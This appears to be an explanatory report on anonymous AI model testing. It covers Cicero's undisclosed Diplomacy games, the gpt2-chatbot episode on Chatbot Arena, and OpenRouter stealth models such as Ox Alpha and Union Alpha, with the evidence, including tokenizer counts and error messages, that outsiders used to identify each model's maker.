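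No message sent during the games showed that a player thought Cicero was an AI. After one game, a player said they suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but other players in the league did not pursue the suspicion. Cicero faced six opponents in each of 40 games and met the average opponent about three times, so people had more chances to recognise it than most of AlphaStar's opponents had.

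The site's rules made Cicero harder to recognize. Players could not see one another's usernames during a game, so they could not easily connect a strange conversation in one game with another in the next. They also had no equivalent of a StarCraft replay, which records exactly how a player selects units and gives commands. Most importantly, they had no particular reason to look for an AI. AlphaStar's opponents had read an announcement and were competing to find the AI, while Cicero's had only a general notice that the website took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI players. No one had told them that their own games were among these.

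AlphaStar's opponents had agreed beforehand that they might play a program. Cicero's opponents learned that they had been negotiating with one only after the research was over, when Meta told all the players.

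## The gpt2-chatbot models on Chatbot Arena in 2024

Unlike Cicero's opponents, visitors to Chatbot Arena in late April 2024 knew there was a model to identify, because an unexplained new name, gpt2-chatbot, had appeared in the site's menu. Many guessed within days that the model came from OpenAI, and an error message on 7 May made this nearly certain. They also judged the quality of its text about right. But almost everyone thought it was just a better text model, and didn't realize that GPT-4o, the model OpenAI was about to announce, could also hold a spoken conversation and produce images.

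### From the first sighting to the announcement

Reports differ about when gpt2-chatbot first appeared. Landymore reported in *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears* that users found it over the weekend of 27 and 28 April. Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024), from the start of May, put its arrival roughly a week earlier. By Monday 29 April it had a large audience. LMSYS took it offline on Tuesday afternoon. VentureBeat's *Mysterious gpt2-chatbot AI model baffles experts* quoted the group as saying it had met "unexpectedly high traffic" and a capacity limit.

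Two renamed versions, im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot, appeared on the night of Monday 6 May, as Gizmodo's *Powerful New Chatbot Mysteriously Returns in the Middle of the Night* reported. In April people could pick gpt2-chatbot from the menu and question it directly, but they could get the new pair only by chance, in the site's blind "battle" mode. This made the votes fairer, though it was inconvenient for anyone who wanted to ask one model a series of questions.

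On 13 May OpenAI announced GPT-4o and confirmed that one of the chatbots had been a version of it. The anonymity period therefore lasted 15 or 16 days by Landymore's account and nearly three weeks by Axios's. For six of those days, none of the chatbots was available.

OpenAI confirmed the identity of only one of the gpt2-chatbot models, so the identities of the others are a little less certain. The original gpt2-chatbot may have been an earlier version of GPT-4o or a different OpenAI model, so people's impressions from April may not quite describe the model OpenAI released.

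### Clues to the maker

The model's answers about its identity were the weakest clue. They described it as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI and based on GPT-4. VentureBeat reported that Andrew Gao, a Stanford student who posted a long thread about the model on X, called this "a weak signal" because many companies train their models on ChatGPT conversations. On 29 April Willison published what seemed to be the model's system prompt, which contained the same description and gave a knowledge cutoff of November 2023. He warned that a system prompt need not be true. When DailyAI asked the model about its odd name, the reply described it as a variant of GPT-4, not GPT-2. These answers were not independent evidence, because a model whose system prompt identifies it as ChatGPT will usually repeat that.

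The quality of the answers narrowed the likely developers to a few companies. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, wrote on 29 April that the model seemed to be at roughly GPT-4's level. Axios reasoned that models this good were rare and usually came from one of the big developers because they were so expensive to build. Reddit users argued over whether it came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Powerful New Chatbot Disappears as Mysteriously as It Arrived*. VentureBeat thought a lesser-known group was still possible and recalled GPT-4chan, a 2022 model whose maker had used the GPT name without any connection to OpenAI. But matching the model's performance would have been much harder for a small group than copying the name.

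The tokenizer was better evidence. Tom's Guide's *What is GPT2?* (2024) noted that Gao, in his thread of 29 April, passed on a report that the model had trouble with the same "special tokens" as OpenAI's other models. Special tokens are markers that a developer reserves for control, such as one that signals the end of a text. FavTutor (2024) quoted an anonymous web page that explained how to test for them. The tester breaks an OpenAI marker by inserting an extra character, then asks the model to repeat the marker without that character. A model that does not use the marker can print it like any other text. gpt2-chatbot either left the marker out or stopped in the middle of its reply, which suggested that its software treated the marker as a command.

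Tom's Guide concluded that even if OpenAI had not made the model, somebody had probably used GPT-4 to create its training data. That would not explain the tokenizer, because training on another model's text doesn't change a model's tokenizer. A better objection is that OpenAI had published its tokenizer, so another developer could have adopted it. Any visitor could still repeat the test, and it pointed to the right company. Outsiders therefore had a well-founded suspicion about the maker by 29 April, two weeks before the attribution.

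Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two more clues, the second much stronger than the first. On 29 April he wrote on X that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". He had first typed "gpt-2", the name of a model OpenAI released in 2019, then edited the post to match the chatbot's spelling. The edit showed that he had heard of the chatbot, but so had most people in the industry by then. On 5 May he posted only "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", a day before a model of that name appeared on the site. He could hardly have guessed the name, so he must have had inside knowledge, most likely because the model was OpenAI's. Gizmodo still wrote on 7 May that it was unclear whether OpenAI had made the models.

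The error message was the best evidence. Willison added it to his notes on 7 May and explained the next day, in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (Willison, 2024), that it was a "429" error, which a web service returns when a user has sent too many requests. The message contained details of OpenAI's API platform, the service through which other companies' software reaches OpenAI's models, so Chatbot Arena was passing visitors' prompts to OpenAI. The message alone didn't rule out a customer's model, because OpenAI let customers adapt some of its models and run them on the same platform. Together with Altman's post of 5 May, however, it made it very unlikely that the models came from another company.

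### What people thought it was

Outsiders were much better at naming the company than at describing the model.

| Guess | Who made or reported it | How it compares with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Willison; the web page that FavTutor quoted | Right about the maker and about a coming release, wrong about the name |
| GPT-5 | A theory that FavTutor reported | Right about the maker, but far too high an estimate of the jump |
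| GPT-2 from 2019, retrained on modern data | Another theory that FavTutor reported | Right about the maker, wrong about the model |
| An improved GPT-4 | Axios; Gao thought it possible | Close on the quality of the text, wrong about how OpenAI built it |
| Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI | A theory that Tom's Guide reported | Wrong about the maker |

Altman told an audience at Harvard on 1 May that the chatbot was not GPT-4.5, a name outsiders had invented for the next release, but he did not say whether it was OpenAI's. His answer did not contradict their broader guess that OpenAI was previewing a model better than GPT-4 but short of GPT-5, which turned out to be roughly right.

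In *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user estimated the likelihood of different explanations for the model. The user gave 15% each to GPT-4.5, an incremental GPT-4 and a second version of OpenAI's tools for building assistants, 10% to a prank and 5% to the GPT-2 design. The remaining 40% went to "other", which the user thought was probably some new way of searching for information. The user understandably didn't list speech, since nothing the model wrote would have suggested it.

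GPT-4o was a new model rather than GPT-4 with extra training. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes a single model trained on text, images and audio together. It also had a new tokenizer, and Willison (2024), in *Hello GPT-4o*, noted on launch day that the vocabulary had grown from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. In OpenAI's examples, the new tokenizer cut a greeting in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33, but the same greeting in English only from 27 to 24.

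If Chatbot Arena showed token counts, outsiders could have used this difference to test the "improved GPT-4" theory, because a developer who trains an existing model further normally keeps its tokenizer. If gpt2-chatbot already had the new tokenizer, the token count for one paragraph of Gujarati would have been enough to show that it was not an adapted GPT-4. The special-token test checks only a few control markers, so it could link the model to OpenAI but could not show whether most of the vocabulary had changed.

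### How strong it seemed

Willison's estimate of how much the model had improved has held up well. On 29 April, he noticed that it made up fewer details than he was used to when he asked it who he was, or who had spoken at past editions of DjangoCon, a programming conference. He took this as a sign that it knew more, but he didn't think the improvement was big enough for a GPT-5. Two weeks later, when the model's name and maker were public, he wrote that GPT-4o did not seem "a huge leap" ahead of GPT-4 in intelligence. OpenAI similarly said that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and did significantly better in other languages.

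Other people's impressions varied more. Gao reported that the model had solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad on its first attempt. Chase McCoy, an engineer at the software company CodeGen, found it better than GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus on all the coding prompts his company used to test new models. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of the University of Wisconsin found a logic puzzle that only gpt2-chatbot could solve, and joked that the task was completely useless. The strongest claim came from the anonymous page that FavTutor quoted, which compared the improvement to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

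More cautious testers saw a smaller difference. Joe Fox, an AI researcher, used his standard prompts about business ideas and did not see a huge leap over GPT-4. Weights & Biases' *I Put gpt2-chatbot's Coding Skills to the Test* asked both models to program simple games, got very similar results and called one round a draw. Testers also disagreed about how often the model invented facts. Willison thought it did so less often, but some testers mentioned in The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) thought it did so more often than GPT-4 Turbo.

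These reports were hard to combine because few people said how many prompts they had tried or how many had failed. Solving an Olympiad problem is impressive, but the model may have seen that problem and its solution in training. Papailiopoulos singled out his puzzle because the model did well on it. The testers' agreement that the model was at least as good as GPT-4 was more useful than any single success, and it was about as much as they could establish.

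Access was also limited. FavTutor reported that in April each user could send gpt2-chatbot eight messages a day, and that the model accepted at most 1,000 an hour from all users combined. In May people had to wait for one of two renamed versions to come up in a random pairing, which one user on OpenAI's forum said usually took two or three rounds. LMSYS had evaluated more than 90 models by then, and if it had drawn evenly from all of them, one of the two would have appeared about once in 22 rounds. The site evidently favoured the new models or drew from a much shorter list. Even so, detecting a modest lead takes hundreds of decisive votes, more than any one visitor was likely to cast.

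### The ratings

LMSYS had the votes but did not publish a rating while the models were anonymous. Its public leaderboard also lagged behind the launch. In *Update the graph to include gpt4-o*, jerpint asked for the new model to be added to a popular chart of Arena scores, and the chart's maintainer replied that the leaderboard did not have the results yet.

Later scores are easy to mix up, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o and they did not score the same.

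| Version of GPT-4o | Arena score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,285 | Coagulopath |
| August 2024 | 1,314 | Tom's Guide |
| November 2024 | 1,360 | Coagulopath |

The May score comes from Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, which gave it after the November version came out, not at launch. Scores from different dates are only roughly comparable, since the site's models and voters change. By August Google's Gemini had taken first place, and the new version of GPT-4o won it back by 17 points, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). The new version was more than 30 points ahead of the May version on coding prompts.

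Coagulopath argued that most of the later rise came from tuning the model to please voters rather than from real advances. The November version lost about fifty points when Arena corrected for the style of its answers, though it stayed in first place. The essay equates the 75-point gap between the May and November versions with a 70% score, but a gap of that size corresponds to about 61%, counting ties as half a win. The May version's rating is the better one to compare with the April testers' impressions, though it too reflects a mixture of capability and style.

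### What a text-only test concealed

Visitors to Chatbot Arena typed questions and read answers, so they could not test how the model handled sound or pictures, the biggest changes in GPT-4o. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had used three models in a row: one turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The middle model received no information about the speaker's tone of voice or whether several people were talking, and it could not laugh or sing. Answers took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o handled the sound itself and answered in 0.32 seconds on average.

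OpenAI also showed GPT-4o generating images with long, legible text and drawing the same character consistently in several pictures. Willison had found no great improvement in the model's intelligence, but he called the audio demonstrations extremely impressive and thought OpenAI might have made major progress on images. His low estimate and his enthusiasm were both reasonable because they were about different abilities.

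The one hint was a line in the system prompt that Willison published in April, which said that image input was enabled. But GPT-4 could already accept images, so the line didn't suggest anything new, and nobody could send the chatbot a picture to test how well it handled images.

Visitors could have tested some of the other improvements through text. They could have compared the model with GPT-4 Turbo in Telugu or Korean, where OpenAI claimed significant gains, but the tests that drew attention were mostly English prompts about code, mathematics and puzzles. Speed was harder to judge because the website was crowded. The site was free, so visitors could not see that the model's price for developers was half that of GPT-4 Turbo.

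OpenAI had a model with speech at least seven weeks before the public saw gpt2-chatbot in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, outside testers looking for risks had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March, and ten of them worked with early versions that took in and produced audio. OpenAI may have had text of the quality that visitors saw in April for less time, because the March versions were unfinished. The card covers testing up to late June, so outsiders learned these dates only after the anonymous test was over.

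The public could not immediately test the new abilities at launch either. Users got text and image input first, and *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality* reported that speech would reach paying customers in the following weeks and image output later. At first, people could judge the speech only from OpenAI's demonstrations.

### Complaints about secrecy

Willison found the lack of transparency "both entertaining and infuriating". He complained that many people were testing the model in parallel but could not answer basic questions about it, such as how much text it could take in at once. Landymore reported that Willison also objected that a publicity stunt would not fit the neutral role of a testing site. Landymore himself thought the affair looked like marketing. Axios said OpenAI might have wanted to build excitement, or just to see how the model did with ordinary users.

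LMSYS answered on 29 April that it had followed its policy. It said that it had worked with several developers to preview new models, and that it would not list these models on the leaderboard until they were public. Willison (2024) added a link to the policy to his notes and on 30 April quoted the passage that lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. The site had published the policy on 1 March 2024, eight weeks before the chatbot appeared, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) pointed out in answer to critics of its private testing.

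This settled whether LMSYS had broken its own rules, but not Willison's practical complaint. LMSYS could have published the model's text limit without naming its maker, as OpenRouter now does for its stealth models. LMSYS also applied anonymity loosely. The earlier preview it cited as a precedent was labelled "mistral-next", which revealed that the model came from the French company Mistral. The label "gpt2-chatbot" did not name OpenAI, but it suggested the company from the start, and anyone who chose the model from the menu in April saw the label before reading any answers. Under Arena's April 2026 rules, each anonymous model gets a unique label.

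## How often outsiders guessed the maker of a codenamed model correctly

The name gpt2-chatbot suggested OpenAI. Most later codenames have revealed less about the maker, and outsiders have had mixed results. Five codenamed models from 2025 and 2026 have both a known maker and a record of what outsiders guessed beforehand. Outsiders were right about two and wrong about two. For the fifth, Union Alpha, they named at least five developers, none of which had made it.

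### Ten models and their makers

Nine of the ten models in the table ran on OpenRouter. The tenth, the video generator HappyHorse, appeared on Video Arena, a ranking of video models run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Most of the makers' names come from OpenRouter and two Chinese articles of August 2026, GeekPark's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* and Zhang Yaqi's (张雅琦) *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上*. OpenRouter updates a stealth model's entry after the reveal. NC-Bench's *openrouter* gives the date of Hunter Alpha's first appearance, and Design for Online gives Owl Alpha's.

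| Codename | First appearance | Leading outside guess | Attribution | Maker and model | Did early claims of strength hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | 3 April 2025 | OpenAI (right) | 14 April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Popular, but no clear claim to check |
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | – | Five days later | Z.ai, GLM-5 | No clear claim to check |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | DeepSeek (wrong) | Eight days later | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | Unsettled |
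| HappyHorse | April 2026 | – | Days later | Alibaba | Led a blind ranking for a time |
| Elephant Alpha | April 2026 | DeepSeek or Moonshot AI (wrong) | By 24 August 2026 | Ant Group, Ling-2.6-flash | The claim was unreliable from the start |
| Owl Alpha | 28 April 2026 | – | By 26 August 2026 | Meituan, LongCat 2.0 | – |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Z.ai (right) | 26 August 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | No, the first score was too high |
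| Union Alpha | 16 September 2026 | Divided, all wrong | By 3 November 2026 | Unbiased, Pareto | Unsettled |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September 2026 | – | By 3 November 2026 | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | Popular, but no clear claim to check |
| Crouton Alpha | 3 November 2026 | – | None by 8 November 2026 | Unknown | – |

For the models with a dash under "leading outside guess", the lists of reveals give the maker but not what people had guessed before. People probably did guess, at least about the popular models.

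Outsiders guessed correctly in two of five cases, which is too few to tell whether they are usually right, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77% (Wilson interval). Adding gpt2-chatbot would make it three out of six. The reasons behind the guesses are more informative. Both correct guesses relied on technical details that anyone could check, while both wrong ones relied heavily on specifications, rumours and what companies had done before.

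The evidence about Quasar Alpha came from the way it exchanged messages with other software. When a language model calls another program, for example to open a file, its request includes an identifying code. Kilo's *Quasar Alpha*, posted on the coding tool's blog a few days after the launch, noted that these codes had OpenAI's format. The model's service also supported a "name" field in messages, which at the time only OpenAI and xAI did. Both are properties of the service that runs the model, so they are evidence of whose servers are answering, and a careful developer can disguise them. For this reason, Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* recommends converting the provider's error messages to a generic form. Roo Code, which makes another coding tool, had offered Quasar Alpha to its users and expected determined ones to identify the maker anyway.

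### How testers recognised Ox Alpha within a day

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter late on 20 August 2026, US Eastern time (the morning of 21 August in China). It accepted text, images and video, and had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. The name gave Chinese readers a clue. That evening, Ifeng's (凤凰网) *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) pointed out that "the ox is coming" (牛来) was a popular phrase. Z.ai later told Bloomberg that it had taken the codename from a recent Chinese film of that title.

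The most detailed early analysis was by Ben Davis, an independent researcher, on 21 August. According to Li Jia (李佳), in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, Davis was "99%" sure that Ox Alpha belonged to Z.ai's GLM-5 series. His best evidence was that Ox Alpha and GLM-5V-Turbo, an existing Z.ai model, used exactly the same number of tokens for each of four test videos. Both models also sampled frames in a way that did not depend on the video's frame rate, used about 147 tokens per second of video, and adjusted the count for the resolution of each frame. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Z.ai's older GLM-4.6V did none of this in the same way. A match on three separate design choices is hard to explain unless the two models share a video component.

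Davis also found a match between Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 in text tests. He sent 25 prompts to both, and Ox Alpha used exactly 75 more tokens each time, as would happen if they shared a tokenizer and Ox Alpha had a fixed hidden prompt. Another tester, whose work Ifeng described the same day, ran eleven tokenizer probes on ten models. Ox Alpha matched GLM on all eleven, and no other company's model matched it on more than four. One probe, a string of digits, took 98 tokens in DeepSeek's tokenizer and 29 in both GLM's and Ox Alpha's.

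Details of the service help distinguish Z.ai from another company that had built on its models, which could have had the same tokenizer and video component. OpenRouter publishes which settings users can change for each model. Two days before Ox Alpha appeared, GLM-5.3 had switched to a more restrictive set that no earlier GLM model had used, and Ox Alpha launched with almost the same set. Zhang Yaqi adds that Ox Alpha returned an unusual error code, 1210, and error messages in Chinese, both of which matched Z.ai's existing models. Roo Code advised hosts to hide messages of this kind. Another company could have copied Z.ai's design, but it would have had little reason to copy its error codes and two-day-old settings.

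Xiaomi was the main rival candidate. It had tested Hunter Alpha on OpenRouter in March, and people reported a tokenizer error that Ox Alpha seemed to share with Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5. Davis's tests made Xiaomi unlikely, since MiMo 2.5 accepted audio and Ox Alpha, like GLM-5V, did not. Others suggested OpenAI, Anthropic or a new American start-up. The advertised capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day added to the speculation, because few companies seemed to have that much computing power. tbreak reported that most guesses still pointed to China.

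On 23 August, SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) correctly reported that no company had admitted to building the model. By then, anyone who repeated Davis's measurements could have been fairly sure who had built it. Z.ai told Bloomberg on 26 August that the model was its own, five days after outsiders had good reason to suspect it. That evening, the company announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

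Davis correctly guessed that Z.ai made Ox Alpha but misidentified the model. He thought it was probably Z.ai's next flagship, with a similar design to GLM-5V-Turbo, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. He based his size estimate partly on speed, since Ox Alpha produced text at a rate within about 6% of GLM-5V-Turbo's. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* gives the actual figures as 320 billion and 18 billion, both less than half of Davis's estimates. Speed is a poor guide to size unless both models run on the same hardware under a similar load. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), Z.ai ran Ox Alpha entirely on Chinese chips. Outsiders could not tell this from the model's answers.

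### How good Ox Alpha was

Davis also reported that Ox Alpha outscored some of the leading models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. It completed eight of the ten tasks he gave it, or 80%. The comparison scores were 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 62% for both GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result was exciting for a free, anonymous model, and it spread quickly.

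Ten tasks are far too few to support the claim. Eight out of ten is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, a range that includes the pass rates of all four other models. A model as good as Fable 5 would pass at least eight of ten typical tasks about 26% of the time, and one as good as GPT-5.6 Sol about 7% of the time. The full benchmark has 113 tasks, and each model on its public leaderboard attempts all of them four times, according to Epoch AI. Li warned that the sample was small and that the models had not had the same number of attempts.

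Davis concluded that Ox Alpha was clearly stronger than GLM-5.3, partly because it solved a task on its first try that GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had each failed four times out of four. It did so without breaking any of the project's 51,469 existing tests. In a longer job, it called outside tools 69 times and made only one error. But with ten tasks, there was a good chance that the new model would do surprisingly well on at least one.

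By 24 August, GeekPark had reported that the score fell to about 63% in a larger retest by users. Two days later, Zhang Yaqi wrote that independent retests broadly agreed with the earlier 80%. The lower figure was almost certainly more accurate. Qubrid reports that Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3-Flash on version 1.1 of the benchmark is 63.4%, and a company has no reason to understate its model's score. At that score, Ox Alpha is level with GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 on these tasks, rather than 15 points or more ahead.

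The model did less well on other tests. Serafim Batzoglou, a researcher, tried it on INDUCTION, a benchmark of more abstract reasoning, where it scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro and only slightly above Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. He had to send 551 requests to get 87 usable results because so many came back empty or with an error, and he couldn't tell whether the model or the OpenRouter connection was at fault. Anyone who tests an anonymous model through an intermediary faces this problem.

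The best independent comparison came after the reveal, from Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57. Eden AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 63, Fable 5 at 62, GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and GLM-5.3 at 60. All About Industries put GLM-5.3-Flash in tenth place. Artificial Analysis' current page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, shows a score of 28, but the firm has apparently changed the scale since then, so the two scores aren't comparable. Ox Alpha was therefore a good model but not a leading one, and Davis was wrong to rank it clearly above GLM-5.3.

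The model's low price was more remarkable. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3-Flash outperformed GLM-5.2, which has about twice as many parameters, at a tenth of the price. Testers couldn't see this price while the model was free, and free access probably added to its popularity. Yicai Global reported that Ox Alpha, as the model was then called, processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the seven days to 25 August, twice as many as the next model, a version of DeepSeek V4.

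Testers identified Ox Alpha's maker within a day but took several days to get a realistic estimate of its strength, mostly because of how each was measured. A token count has little or no sampling error, so 25 prompts can be enough to test whether two tokenizers match. A pass rate from ten programming tasks has a very large sampling error, and each further task takes time and computing power.

The video model HappyHorse appeared on Video Arena in April 2026 with no company name or launch event, and for a time it ranked first, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. A few days after people started talking about it, Alibaba confirmed that one of its teams had built it. Video Arena ranked the model while it was still anonymous, so outsiders could follow its strength without running any tests. They had less evidence of who made it than they would have had for a text model,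 because a video clip has no wording to classify, and viewers who only compare finished clips can't question the model or count its tokens.

### Hunter Alpha, the model people took for DeepSeek V4

Many people wrongly thought Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. It appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 together with a smaller model, Healer Alpha. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* described the model as having a trillion parameters, a million-token context window and a design suited to long autonomous tasks.

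Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (18 March 2026) called the circumstantial evidence that DeepSeek was the maker "substantial". When Reuters tested Hunter Alpha, the model described itself as Chinese and trained mainly in Chinese, with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot. Its size and context window matched rumours about DeepSeek's V4, which had already missed five expected release dates, so a secret test seemed a natural explanation for the delay.

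None of this evidence singled out DeepSeek. A model's account of itself is unreliable, and even if the cutoff date was right, another company could have stopped collecting data in the same month. The comparison with V4 relied on rumours that nobody could check. Hunter Alpha also lacked one of the rumoured features, the ability to handle images as well as text, which only Healer Alpha had.

Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha after eight days as an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to Mentat. Outsiders could have guessed correctly. AI CERTs reported that specialists had compared Hunter Alpha's output with both DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models before the reveal. But most people knew Xiaomi as a maker of phones and electric cars, and they were waiting for a new model from DeepSeek.

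The mistake also weakened the test, because users who thought they were trying DeepSeek V4 still had a company's name in mind. Hunter Alpha processed about 160 billion tokens before the reveal, and some of the enthusiasm for it may have been enthusiasm for DeepSeek. Early testers liked being able to give the model many documents at once but found its accuracy uneven.

DeepSeek was also one of the two leading guesses for the maker of a 100-billion-parameter stealth model that was probably Elephant Alpha. The other was Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. gentic.news based these guesses on community speculation and on both companies' history of releasing models through OpenRouter. The model turned out to be Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI. gentic.news also reported that Elephant Alpha had beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on an OpenRouter leaderboard that averaged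 several benchmarks, but OpenRouter's leaderboard ranks models by use. Both rivals dated from 2024, so beating them in April 2026 would not have shown that Elephant Alpha was a leading model.

### Union Alpha and the missing candidate

Union Alpha appeared on 16 September 2026, three weeks after Z.ai had claimed Ox Alpha. OpenRouter advertised "frontier-level performance" but published no benchmark scores. Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* collected the guesses from the first days:

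| Guess | Reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol | Its style resembled GPT's, it named OpenAI as its maker when asked, and OpenAI had just promised a big release | It lacked the output format and markers typical of OpenAI's models |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.4 | One user found its tokenizer identical to that of every GLM model since GLM 5 | Its context window was a quarter the size of Ox Alpha's, and Z.ai had only just released a model |
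| Alibaba's Qwen 4.0 | Another user's token counts pointed to Qwen, and the model was slow | Nobody confirmed the counts |
| Mistral | It answered politically sensitive questions, and Mistral had not released a flagship for some time | Developers can change how a model handles such questions |
| A new version of Anthropic's Claude Opus | Wallstreetcn lists the guess without a reason | – |

All five guesses were wrong. OpenRouter later identified Union Alpha as Pareto, from a developer called Unbiased. Outsiders had considered only well-known companies, and Unbiased was not among them. Automatic classifiers also fail when the right answer is not among the options they know, which is called the open-set problem, and people do no better when they have never heard of the developer.

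People guessed that Union Alpha came from Z.ai partly because Ox Alpha, one of Z.ai's GLM models, had just appeared under a codename on OpenRouter. They had likewise thought of Xiaomi when Ox Alpha appeared, because of Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha. A developer that has tested in secret may well do so again, as Z.ai did after Pony Alpha, but OpenRouter's stealth models have come from many companies, so the developer most recently revealed isn't an especially good guess for the next model.

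KC, a Chinese user who favoured OpenAI as the maker, found that Union Alpha's token counts matched those of Meta's Llama 3 in 13 of 21 short tests. But the count sometimes changed when KC repeated the same input. A tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time, so KC suspected that the provider was deliberately disguising the counts or that the service was measuring them wrongly.

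Another possible explanation comes from a promotional website called Union Alpha, whose ownership is unclear. It described the product as an "orchestrator" that sends each prompt to several language models at once and combines their answers. If that is correct, the testers who found traces of GLM, Qwen, Llama and GPT may each have detected a model that was really there. The testers' methods rely on a single model answering. The company that built an orchestrator may not have made any of the models in it, so correctly identifying one of them could still lead to the wrong maker.

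It was also unclear how capable Union Alpha was. A user called Ananth reported a DeepSWE score of 74, equal to GPT-6 Astra's. Mike Gannotti and his team ran 157 tests of their own. Union Alpha passed 136, one fewer than a Qwen model they ran on their own computer. That difference is too small to show which model is better, and results from a private set of questions are hard to compare with anyone else's. The team also found it better than Ox Alpha at coding, mathematics and reasoning, and worse at writing. Others complained that Union Alpha was extremely slow, or that it kept thinking and never answered.

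### Models that are missing from the table

The table shows mostly models that somebody noticed and a developer later claimed. OpenRouter and the press record much more about these than about models that attract little interest and disappear. Aurora Alpha may be one of the latter. NC-Bench lists it as a stealth model from 9 February 2026 and gives it a score a few points below Hunter Alpha's, but neither GeekPark nor Zhang Yaqi includes it among the models whose makers came forward.

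This probably makes the models look stronger than codenamed models usually are. A developer whose test goes well has good reason to claim the model and advertise its popularity. If the test goes badly, the developer can change or drop the model without anyone connecting the company with the failure. Crouton Alpha's developer may still claim it or stay anonymous. Its maker was unknown five days after launch, but Z.ai took about that long to confirm that it had made Pony Alpha.

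The effect on the count of correct guesses is harder to predict. Models that nobody claims are often the hardest to identify, so leaving them out makes outsiders look more accurate. Journalists may also find a correct early guess more interesting once they know the answer. On 26 August, with the answer known, Zhang Yaqi credited the developer community with working out Ox Alpha's identity in 24 hours. Articles from 21 August confirm this, but there is no such record for most of the other models. However, a quick and uncontroversial identification may never become a story, unlike a mystery that lasts for a week. Outsiders may have easily identified Pony Alpha, HappyHorse and Space Bunny Alpha without much publicity.

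A fairer count would include every stealth model from the day it appears, even those no developer ever claims, and record the leading guesses at a fixed time, such as 48 hours later.

### Who still tests this way

Seven of the nine identified models in the table came from Chinese companies. OpenAI's only entry is from April 2025, and Google and Anthropic do not appear. GeekPark notes that OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have used OpenRouter's stealth programme, but argues that Chinese companies now gain the most from it. Developers abroad have often heard of these companies without trying their models, and a free model with a mysterious name gives them a reason to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no trouble getting developers to try a new release, so they have less to gain from a codename.

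Many recent stealth models are also not their makers' strongest. Ox Alpha, Elephant Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha all became "Flash" models, which is usually the name for faster and cheaper versions, and OpenRouter describes Crouton Alpha as lightweight. A cheap model is much easier to give away for a week. One Reddit user argued against the theory that Union Alpha was an OpenAI flagship because they doubted the company would be so generous.

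None of the identified models from 2026 shows that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic tested its strongest system on the public under a codename, but this doesn't prove that they have stopped. Crouton Alpha could belong to any of them. Large developers can also test in secret more conveniently on voting sites, where each visitor gets only a few answers and cannot easily run the measurements that exposed Ox Alpha. Google used Arena this way in August 2025 for the image model known as nano-banana. If a company withdraws a model from a voting site without releasing it, outsiders may never find out whose it was.

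## What an audit of Chatbot Arena found about private testing

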